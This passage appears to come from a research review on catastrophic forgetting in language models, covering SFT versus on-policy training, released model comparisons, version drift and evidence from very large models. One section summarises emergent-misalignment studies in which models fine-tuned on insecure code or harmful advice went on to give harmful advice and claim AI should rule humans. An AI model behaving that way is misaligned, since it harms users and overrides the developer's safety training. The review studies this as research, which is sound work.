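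They also argue that *RL's Razor* measures KL divergence on the wrong prompts. What matters for an old task is how much the model's behaviour has changed on that task, and the new task is a good guide only if the two are similar. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

B · √(H · KL / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. For answers of 1,000 tokens and a divergence of just 0.001 per token, the bound allows a loss of 71% of the reward range. It identifies a relevant quantity but is far too loose to predict how much a model will forget.

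Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence than *RL's Razor* suggests, with a correlation of 0.52 across their experiments. In one case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own initial answers forgot more than one trained on a stronger model's answers, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was smaller.

On-policy data may also be insufficient to prevent forgetting when the aim is to learn new facts. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on news-style and biomedical documents. Training on the model's own rephrasings caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. Their alternative trained the model to predict a sentence as if it had just read the preceding part of the document.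 This caused much less forgetting, although it used sentences from the documents, not text written by the model.

### From 7 billion parameters to 350 billion

If a change of settings can reverse a ranking within one 7-billion-parameter model, a comparison at a single setting is weak evidence about a model fifty times larger. The larger model would probably need different settings, so the ranking could change even if size had no effect. Larger models are usually trained at lower learning rates, which could incidentally reduce the forgetting SFT causes, or larger models could start to forget at correspondingly lower rates. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models in the experiments are too close in size to distinguish between these possibilities.

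The ranking would be more likely to hold for frontier models if the mechanism behind it didn't depend on model size. Neither the KL account nor the explanation in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) includes parameter count. In the paper's simplified model, which outputs a single token, SFT learns the style of its examples as well as their meaning, and fitting the style can disturb earlier answers even when every example is correct. Reinforcement learning avoids this source of interference because it rewards all correct answers equally.

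Size can still affect the inputs to such a mechanism. A larger model may already write much like the expert whose answers it is learning from, in which case SFT would change it less, though examples from a weaker source could change it more. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the ranking also depended on the starting model. When the model had a single peak of probability, SFT caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When it had separate peaks for old and new tasks, reinforcement learning could move the new peak and leave the old one almost untouched. They think real language models resemble the second case, but reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting in their simulation when the new target was far away.

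The more transferable claim is therefore that a model forgets less when training changes its behaviour less, whichever method is used. *RL's Razor* states that it is still unknown whether this relation holds at frontier scale.

### The comparison above 100 billion parameters

No published experiment appears to compare forgetting under SFT and on-policy training in a model with more than 100 billion parameters, with both methods tuned for retention. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closest in *MOPD*. They used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then combined their skills in one model. In on-policy distillation, their preferred method, the combined model writes answers and learns from the relevant specialist's token probabilities.

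One study compared several methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a scale on which 0 is the starting model and 1 matches the specialist models. On-policy distillation scored 0.937, and SFT on the specialists' answers scored 0.824. Reinforcement learning on one field after another scored 0.775, partly because performance in mathematics declined during the later software training. One on-policy method therefore scored above SFT and another scored below it.

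For the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, Ma and colleagues report results only for on-policy distillation. On all seven benchmarks, the combined model beat the specialists or scored within 2.2 points of them, but there was no SFT version to compare it with. The benchmarks also cover skills the specialists were trained in, so they are weak evidence about whether the model lost unrelated abilities.

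Other developers have made similar choices. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the models whose training includes on-policy distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that SFT never teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes, but offers no measured comparison. On-policy distillation doesn't always preserve a model's gains, either. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps of this training and then declined. Developers evidently find the method useful, but their use of it doesn't show how well SFT would have done with settings chosen to limit forgetting.

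## Comparisons of released models

Researchers can also study forgetting without training anything. Developers of open-weight models often publish a model before and after a stage of training, and anyone with the hardware to run them can compare their answers. Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, so these comparisons can include models that most research groups couldn't fine-tune. They also show the effects of developers' own training methods, but researchers can't control the data or settings.

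Harmon and colleagues studied nearly 30 pairs of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each pair's answers item by item on 12 public benchmarks covering about 100 topics.

### The correction for guessing

Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no wrong answer becomes right. Then 10% of its answers have gone from right to wrong, but some of those may have been lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many in two steps:

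1. A model that guesses evenly among four options gets one answer right for every three it gets wrong. This model was wrong on 20% of questions, so about 6.7% of its answers were lucky.
2. After training, the model is wrong on 30% of questions. If the same share of the lucky answers went wrong, chance accounts for 30% of 6.7%, or 2%.

With k options, F for the share of answers that went from right to wrong, and a for accuracy, the corrected figure is

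F_true = F − (1 − a_before)·(1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

This gives 8% for the example. (The paper says "about 6%" for the same numbers, which doesn't match its own formula.)

The correction is probably too small because it assumes that correct guesses are no more likely than other correct answers to become wrong after training. A model that guesses again on those questions would miss three out of four, so chance would account for 5 points instead of 2.

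INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, gives a rough idea of how much noise remains in practice, because Harmon and colleagues suspect that its further reinforcement learning barely changed it. After the correction, it had lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4% compared with the model before that training. If it had reshuffled all its guesses, about 3% would have remained in each direction, so real models seem to repeat many of their guesses.

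### Results by stage and size

The table shows corrected forgetting for the four kinds of training that Harmon and colleagues could follow across at least three model sizes. The first figure is the loss in percentage points. The figure in brackets is that loss as a share of the answers the model knew beforehand, calculated from the ceilings they published.

| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
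| Further pretraining on code (Qwen2.5) | 6.8 (13%) | 7.6 (13%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.4 (9%) |
| Instruction tuning (Qwen2.5) | 8.5 (17%) | 8.2 (14%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.7 (9%) |
| Instruction tuning (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 13.0 (27%) | 10.9 (19%) | 8.9 (13%) | 8.4 (12%) |
| Reasoning training on a small dataset (s1.1) | – | 7.7 (12%) | 5.3 (7%) | 3.9 (5%) |

Further pretraining on code caused low to moderate forgetting and brought few gains elsewhere. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 7.6 points and gained 6.2, so an ordinary average would have shown little change. Further pretraining on mathematics caused more forgetting, and a model of the same size lost 12.9 points.

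Instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, caused similar losses but larger gains, especially in mathematics. Reasoning training that started from a pretrained model usually produced even larger gains. QwQ-32B lost 5.4 points overall and gained 10.3. Harmon and colleagues point out that much of this gain may come from models learning to answer the question as asked.

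Results varied most when developers took a model that already followed instructions and trained it on a large reasoning dataset. Losses ranged from 1.3 to 28.8 points, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the range. Averaging the weights of three 7-billion-parameter models with those of the original models did not reliably repair the losses, and one averaged model lost 33.5 points.

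Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget slightly less. The effect looks stronger when the loss is measured as a share of what the model knew rather than in points. In instruction tuning, the loss fell by about a fifth in points between 3 and 32 billion parameters, but by almost half as a share. The share lost continues to fall up to 32 billion parameters, which is evidence against the idea that the benefit of size levels off at three or four billion.

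Part of the decline could still come from guessing. If the models reshuffled all their guesses and every question had four options, the correction would leave about 4.7 points of false forgetting at 3 billion parameters and 3.8 at 32 billion. That 0.9-point difference is half of the fall from 8.5 to 6.7. Crowding could also contribute, because if Qwen pretrained every size on the same amount of text, the smallest model had about eleven times as many tokens per parameter as the largest.

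The trend also doesn't hold for every kind of question. In instruction tuning, the smallest model lost 30% of its known answers in logic, while the largest lost 6%. In the tests that Harmon and colleagues group as "knowledge", the loss rose from 14% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest.

### Why developers' models forget less

Harmon and colleagues report far less forgetting than they would expect from continual-learning experiments. The size of this gap depends on whether forgetting is measured in points or as a proportion. The largest BLOOMZ model in the five-task experiment lost 7.5 points on MMLU, slightly less than the 8.2 points the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost to instruction tuning across all tests. But BLOOMZ's loss was 93% of its margin above chance, whereas the Qwen model lost 14% of what it knew and gained more answers than it lost.

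Model size explains little of this gap, because many of the released models are no larger than those in the experiments. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, losses ranged from 7.6 to 28.8 points depending on training. That range is much wider than the difference in loss between the smallest and largest models in any row of the table.

Broad training data is a more likely explanation. Two developers started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it on large reasoning datasets. OpenThinker3, trained on a mix of fields, lost 8.4 points, while Nemotron Code Reasoning, trained on code, lost 17.7. Some of Nemotron's loss came from formatting, because the model often put its answer inside Python code or gave a number when the test asked for a letter. Harmon and colleagues saw the same problem when they tested code-trained base models without worked examples, where forgetting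 looked large mostly because the answers were hard to find among the code.

Careful tuning probably also helps. Joshi and colleagues showed that changing the settings can remove most of the forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter model, and developers have strong reasons to look for such settings. They can also discard training runs that damage the model, so the released models come from the successful runs. Because developers rarely publish failed runs, outsiders can't tell how much of the low forgetting comes from good data and how much from this selection.

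Small-model experiments may therefore overstate forgetting in frontier models for reasons unrelated to size. A team that fine-tunes a very large model on narrow data, without the developer's data mix or testing, could still see similar forgetting.

### What differs besides size

Developers don't train models of every size the same way. DeepSeek published two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which lost 8.7 and 6.0 points respectively. The smaller one started from a version of Qwen already specialised in mathematics and the larger one from the general version, so the difference in points lost could come from either the starting point or the size.

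Newer models also differ from older ones in many ways besides size. OpenThinker-7B lost 12.6 points, and the later OpenThinker2-32B lost only 2.9. OpenThinker3-7B, which came later still, lost 8.4, so more than 40% of that improvement appeared without any increase in size.

There are also too few large pairs. All the 32-billion-parameter models descend from one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, so an unusual feature of that model would affect every result at that size. For larger models, Harmon and colleagues cite only a DeepSeek report that a 67-billion-parameter model got worse at completing sentences after instruction tuning. Adding more pairs from the same few families would make the averages more precise, but wouldn't separate the effect of size from that of the training recipe.

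The comparison also requires that one model was trained from the other. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the new version in each update within a family failed between 10 and 17 problems that the old version had solved, which the paper calls negative flips. In two of the five updates within a family, the internal states of the old and new models have different sizes, so the new model can't simply be the old one after more training. It may never have learned to solve the problems it failed, so these failures aren't necessarily forgetting.

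### Closed models observed over time

Outsiders can still compare successive versions of a closed model by asking them the same questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows some of its results for GPT-4.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
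| Code that runs and passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions requiring several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |

A drop in score can be misleading. In the code results, the June version wrote more correct programs but surrounded them with formatting marks that stopped them from running. Similarly, the March version did badly on the search questions because it didn't write its answers in the form the search software required.

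The result for prime numbers caused the most alarm. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the paper, repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. The reply concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost a capability.

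The researchers then added composite numbers to their own test, which produced the figures in the table. The March version's 84% looks better than the reply would suggest, probably because the two groups chose different composites. The reply excluded numbers with any factor below 30, while the revised paper drew composites at random, most of which have a small factor that makes them easy to identify as composite.

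Format is a less convincing explanation for the drop on the medical exam. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points and 12.2% of answers changed, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong. Forgetting could explain this, but so could the shorter reasoning that the June version often gave.

Newer versions do worse than older ones on some tests. In *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine visual cues into a whole, GPT-5.5 scored 15.6% and the older GPT-5.1 scored 22.3%. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 21.2% of the work, compared with 25.3% for 3.7 Flash and 21.0% for 3.6 Flash, all with the same supporting software. Claude Opus 4.8 was less accurate than Opus 4.7 on the science problems in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026).

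These are exceptions to a strong upward trend. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six Gemini models from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The odds of a correct answer were over 50 times higher for the newest model than for the oldest, though the models improved much more slowly at noticing what was missing from a picture. When researchers run many tests on many versions, some scores will fall even if the models lose nothing overall.

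### Why a worse version may not have forgotten anything

Developers of closed models rarely say whether a new version is the old one with more training or a separately pretrained model. Only a model that has been trained further can forget in the sense used here. Even when the parameters stay the same, the service around them can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists developer instructions, safety filters, search tools and request routing among the parts that can affect a model's answers. None of the nine providers it examined published enough information for an outsider to verify that the served model was the one described in its safety evaluations.

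In 2026, users could easily have mistaken problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for forgetting. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning during a session, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". The company had also lowered the default amount of reasoning and told the model to write less, and the instruction to write less lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. None of these changes altered the model's parameters, and Anthropic reversed or fixed them all within weeks.

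A model may also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, both run under the same model name in OpenAI's API. Negative behaviours were about ten times as common as positive ones in the August test conversations, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October. The August results came from another benchmark's original run, so differences in test methods may have contributed to the reversal.

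Outsiders can detect some changes to a model more reliably by tracking its output probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. In experiments on open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But new hardware or a changed instruction can also shift these probabilities, and the method doesn't distinguish between the causes.

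Researchers also need to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary between runs. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave each of two versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, answers differed on 27% of questions, which is too large a change to be explained by variation between runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such a repeat a null test and argues that a reported change means little without one.

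A model can change even if its answers on a test stay the same. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. A closed model tested with reasoning on could likewise pass the same test before and after an update, yet behave differently for customers who turn reasoning off to save money.

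## Reports from models above 100 billion parameters

Direct measurements of forgetting in models above 100 billion parameters are scarce, and the most useful ones are several years old. Two developers' papers, from 2022 and 2023, give test scores before and after further training for three model sizes each, the largest well above 100 billion. OpenAI's largest model lost more than its two smaller ones, while Google's largest lost almost nothing. Recent technical reports describe elaborate steps to limit forgetting but rarely publish the scores needed to measure how much occurred.

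### InstructGPT at three sizes

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions like those its customers wrote. OpenAI first trained each model on answers written by people, mixed with 10% pretraining data. It then used the same kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback as Bai and colleagues, whose preference model corresponds to OpenAI's reward model.

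People preferred the resulting answers, but the models got worse on several public benchmarks. OpenAI's researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and they worried that it would give users a reason to choose more capable but less aligned models. They therefore trained another set of models with heavy replay, adding eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining data during reinforcement learning for every answer the models wrote.

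The table shows how many points scores changed from GPT-3's when the prompt included worked examples. The first number in each cell is for training without replay during reinforcement learning, and the second is for training with it. SQuADv2, QuAC and DROP test reading comprehension.

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −10.8, −0.5 | −10.0, +1.5 | −17.8, +0.2 |
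| QuAC | −4.2, +3.4 | −1.2, +0.6 | −9.4, +1.6 |
| DROP | −3.8, −1.5 | −3.0, −0.7 | −7.5, −1.9 |
| French to English | −9.7, −3.7 | −5.5, −1.9 | −13.4, −3.2 |

The two smaller models would have given a misleading forecast. Without replay, the loss shrank between 1.3 and 6 billion parameters on all four tests, but was largest at 175 billion. The largest model did start with higher scores, but it also lost a larger share of them. On SQuADv2 it lost 26% of its starting score, compared with 18% for the smallest model and 16% for the middle one. (Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, by contrast, improved on standard tests after broadly similar training.)

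It is unclear why the largest model did worst. In the stage before reinforcement learning, it had the lowest learning rate of the three, which should have reduced forgetting, though it also processed fewer examples per step. All three models learned from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. The model of that size lost the least, but the paper doesn't test whether the matching size mattered.

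Some of the loss probably reflects a change in how the models phrased their answers. The reading tests score word overlap with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. The DROP results fit this explanation. The largest model trained with replay scored 15.2 without worked examples, far below GPT-3's 27.5. When given examples that showed what an answer should look like, it scored 33.3, close to GPT-3's 35.3.

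### What replay did at 175 billion parameters

In OpenAI's experiments, replay helped the largest model most, adding 18 points on SQuADv2 compared with 10 to 11 points in the smaller models. The forgetting formula of Bethune and colleagues gives the opposite pattern, with replay preventing much more forgetting in small models. But they measured loss on pretraining text after ordinary fine-tuning, and without replay their small models forgot the most, while in OpenAI's experiments the largest model did.

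The replay weight also carried over to larger models. In the smallest model, weighting the pretraining text by 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. The researchers report that a weight of 27.8 seemed to work well at every size up to 175 billion parameters, 135 times the size of the smallest. This is rare direct evidence that a setting that limits forgetting in a small model also works in a very large one. However, 27.8 may not have been the best weight for the large model, since the sweep they describe covers only the smallest.

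OpenAI also tried to prevent the losses by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the lost scores, and it made the model much worse at its new task. The penalty applied to answers to customers' prompts, not to the benchmark questions, so its failure fits the argument of Luo, Wang and colleagues that staying close to the original model on a new task doesn't guarantee staying close on old ones. OpenAI reports this test only for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether a stronger penalty would have worked at 175 billion.

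Replay can also interfere with learning, though it may have interfered less in the larger models here. The training was partly meant to make answers more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, reinforcement learning without replay raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 33 percentage points in the smallest model and 50 in the largest. With replay, the smallest model kept only 28% of that gain, the middle one 72% and the largest 87%. Marek and colleagues similarly found that strong replay keeps a model near its capacity from learning but interferes little when the model has capacity to spare. The pattern on TruthfulQA was much less regular when the researchers worded the prompt differently, so it is only weak evidence that size helps.

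### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

The same paper includes models that OpenAI trained only on the human-written answers. They allow a rough comparison of SFT with on-policy training at 175 billion parameters, although the researchers tuned neither method for retention.

At that size, SFT lowered the SQuADv2 score by 3.9 points and the translation score by 4.9, and slightly raised the scores on QuAC and DROP. Reinforcement learning without replay did worse on all four. In the smallest model, the two methods differed much less, and SFT did slightly worse than reinforcement learning on SQuADv2. The usual finding from small models that on-policy training causes less forgetting therefore did not hold in this large model.

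The comparison is an imperfect test of that finding because the reinforcement learning models had already gone through a round of SFT, so their losses come from two stages. They also learned from a model of human preferences, whereas most of the recent small-model experiments reward answers that a program can check. A preference model may push a language model towards longer or more conversational answers, which would lower its scores on these reading tests. But the result shows that a very large model can still forget when it learns from its own answers.

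### A language model that learned to see

*PaLM-E* (2023) describes how Google connected an image-processing network to its PaLM language models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, then trained each combination to answer questions about pictures and plan actions for robots. Most of the training data paired images with text. Only 0.5% was plain text from Wikipedia, so the data contained little that would help prevent forgetting.

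They then compared each model with the original PaLM on 21 language benchmarks, four of which require the model to write an answer. The table shows percentage scores before and after training. It lists the average for those four benchmarks, then TriviaQA, which is one of them, and then HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations.

| PaLM size | Written answers | TriviaQA | HellaSwag |
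|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32.4 → 4.1 | 48.5 → 10.1 | 68.2 → 48.4 |
| 62 billion | 47.8 → 18.4 | 72.7 → 31.8 | 79.7 → 75.3 |
| 540 billion | 53.8 → 51.7 | 81.4 → 74.6 | 83.6 → 83.5 |

The smallest model lost 87% of its average score for written answers, the middle one 62% and the largest 4%. The effect of size on HellaSwag is also clearer after correcting for guesses. In the same order, the models lost 46%, 8% and less than 1% of their performance above chance.

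This is the strongest published sign that forgetting can nearly disappear in a very large model. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted so small a loss. The models with 8 and 62 billion parameters lost 28 and 29 points on written answers, so a researcher who stopped there could have concluded that size didn't matter. As a share of the starting score, the loss did fall between those two sizes. But a straight line through those two shares, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives a loss of about 34% at 540 billion parameters, nearly nine times the actual figure.

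The largest model's average score hides some of its losses. Its score on TriviaQA, which tests facts recalled from memory, fell by 6.8 points, while its score on predicting the last word of a passage rose by 1.5. Knowledge tests also stood out in Harmon and colleagues' comparison of released models, where larger models forgot less except on those tests.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training per parameter. If the three PaLM models were pretrained on the same amount of text, the smallest had 67 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest and may have been closer to the limit of what it could store. If they also received the same amount of new data, the smallest had 67 times as much of that per parameter too. In the Pythia experiments, large models that seemed stable began to forget when they were trained on more new text, and the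 largest PaLM-E could do the same.

A developer can also avoid forgetting by freezing the language model and training only the parts that process images. The model's language scores then stay the same, but it may learn less. The smallest PaLM-E scored 70.3 on a test of questions about pictures when its language model was frozen and 76.2 when it was not.

PaLM-E and InstructGPT report conflicting results for their largest models, but they trained those models for different purposes and with different methods. PaLM-E trained its models on fixed examples of a new kind of input, while InstructGPT trained its models to change how they answer text prompts, which is closer to what the benchmarks measure. One possible explanation is that large models can learn to handle a new kind of input with little interference, yet still change their answers a great deal when training rewards them for doing so.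 Testing this would require both kinds of training on the same set of models.

### Minerva and the missing measurements

A year before PaLM-E, another Google team had a chance to measure forgetting in the same three sizes of PaLM. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained these models further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers to make Minerva. General text from PaLM's pretraining data made up 5% of the training mixture at every size.

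The largest Minerva model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.8% to 33.6%. On the science and technology questions in MMLU, it rose from 58.7% to 63.9%. The team reports tests only in mathematics and science, so the results don't show whether Minerva got worse at translation, history or conversation. Three members of the team, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, had also published the study that found larger pretrained networks more resistant to forgetting.

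Minerva therefore can't show whether 5% replay is enough at 540 billion parameters. Even if it had reported tests of other abilities, the three sizes would have been hard to compare. The smallest model trained on 164 billion tokens of the new mixture, about 19 per parameter, and the largest on 26 billion, about 0.05 per parameter. If the largest had forgotten least, its much lighter training could have been the reason.

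### What recent technical reports reveal

Developers now train their largest models in many more stages, and several describe forgetting as a practical problem. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. After SFT, the model's developers used reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for work with software tools, and then for general conversation. They state that optimising for one goal after another can cause "cumulative degradation" of earlier abilities.

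To recover those abilities, they added a final stage of on-policy distillation in which the teachers are copies of the model saved at the ends of earlier stages. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage". The prompts come from the training sets of those stages. The push on each token is the natural logarithm of the saved copy's probability divided by the current model's, and a positive push makes the token more likely. If the saved copy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, the push is +0.69. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, it is −1.39. If they are equal, it is zero.

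GLM-5's developers write that this stage recovers earlier skills quickly, but their account of it gives no scores from before and after. Without those scores, readers can't tell how much the model had forgotten, which abilities suffered or how much of the loss the stage repaired. The developers could produce them without any new training by running the same tests on the final model and on each of the saved copies they kept as teachers.

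NVIDIA's reports describe other precautions. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a model with about 120 billion parameters, the company mixed all the tasks together in the main stage of reinforcement learning, partly to keep performance from falling on individual tasks. It trained the model separately on long software engineering problems because these were too slow to include in the mixture. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it added distillation from several specialist models to the consecutive stages of reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 10% of the distillation mixture for the Super model is a "self-anchor", apparently meant to keep the model close to its own earlier behaviour.

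These choices suggest that forgetting remains a concern in models above 100 billion parameters, since developers would be unlikely to use computing time on a problem they never saw. But they may also add such stages as a precaution, or because combining specialists is convenient. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 combines its specialists in one joint stage while GLM-5 runs its stages in sequence, and that neither developer compares the two approaches. It also cites research in which SFT and on-policy distillation were nearly equally accurate at combining specialists trained from one shared model. The on-policy part of these methods may therefore matter less than their popularity suggests.

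Very large models can also lose performance during training for reasons other than forgetting. GLM-5 uses a form of sparse attention in which an indexer selects the 2,048 earlier tokens most relevant to the current one. Some versions of the selection software didn't always make the same selection for the same input, and with them performance fell drastically after a few steps of reinforcement learning. The developers solved this by using a version that did, and they also kept the indexer's parameters fixed. Someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken the collapse for catastrophic forgetting, and an experiment on a small model without an indexer could not have predicted it.

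### Experiments on closed models

Few researchers have measured forgetting in a closed model by training it. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports that ten closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 27.7 to 45.9 points on coding tasks after further training. The paper gives a learning rate and batch size for this training, but it also states that the models' weights were inaccessible and names no fine-tuning service that could have done the work. These figures can't count as evidence of forgetting without an explanation of how anyone trained the models. The paper also reports losses of 34 to 47 points in ten open-weight models, and other researchers should reproduce those results before anyone relies on them.

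The best-known experiment to fine-tune closed and open models on the same data measured behaviour rather than test scores. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice or saying that AI should rule over humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. This is related to alignment forgetting, because narrow training weakened behaviour that the developer had trained in earlier.

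The effect also appeared in open models, but more weakly. The rate was about 5% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the open model that behaved most like GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini, a smaller closed model, showed almost no effect on the same questions. Size is only one possible reason for these differences. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o. The researchers also trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service but used LoRA for the open models.

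Later work showed that the training data can matter more than the model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the insecure code with harmful advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Small open models then gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, twice the rate that insecure code had produced in GPT-4o. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

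The direction of the effect therefore held across a wide range of models, but its strength depended heavily on the training data. However, by the time anyone produced the effect in very small models, they already knew what to look for. A small model can be useful for studying an effect first seen in a large one but still be a poor way to discover it. Someone who had run only the original insecure-code experiment, and only on a small model, might have seen a few strange answers and dismissed them as noise.

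## How well small models have predicted large ones in pretraining research

Developers can't afford to try every idea at full size, so they run most pretraining experiments on small models and apply the results to large ones. They can often check these predictions against the finished large model, so pretraining research has a much longer record of tested predictions than forgetting research. Small models have predicted the loss of large ones well, but their benchmark scores less reliably. They usually identify the better of two training datasets.

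### Predicting the loss

The best-known success appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, the company predicted the model's final loss on a sample of its own code that was not in the training data. It had trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this curve to their results:

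L(C) = a·C^b + c

C is the compute used in training, and a, b and c are constants. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and the loss approaches c. OpenAI reports high accuracy but gives no figure for the error.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so if a developer increases both at the same rate, 10,000 times the compute means about 100 times the parameters. Extrapolating Bethune and colleagues' forgetting formula to a model with 100 billion parameters would involve a somewhat smaller increase in parameters, though the formula predicts a different quantity.

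GPT-4 and the smaller models shared a training method, and a curve fitted to small models may fail when the method changes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining losses of successive OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This trend is plotted against release date rather than compute, so it doesn't refute any scaling law, but extending the 2022–2025 trend would soon have overestimated the loss.

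Small models also need careful tuning before they show a usable trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

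Small models need so many trials because fewer settings work well for them. Of randomly chosen combinations, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A short search will therefore often leave a small model well short of its best loss while a larger one comes close, which distorts any curve fitted to both. The extra trials are practical because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

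Even well-tuned small models provide little information about very large ones. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the predicted loss at large sizes is almost entirely the constant, which small models barely constrain. In a comparison of two transformer designs, the one that did worse in the experiments would eventually overtake the other if each had its own constant, but not if they shared one. The constant E in the forgetting formula creates the same problem.

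### Why benchmark scores are harder to predict

The loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the correct token, whereas accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the best wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer because it gives that answer twice the probability, but it gets the question wrong and the small model gets it right.

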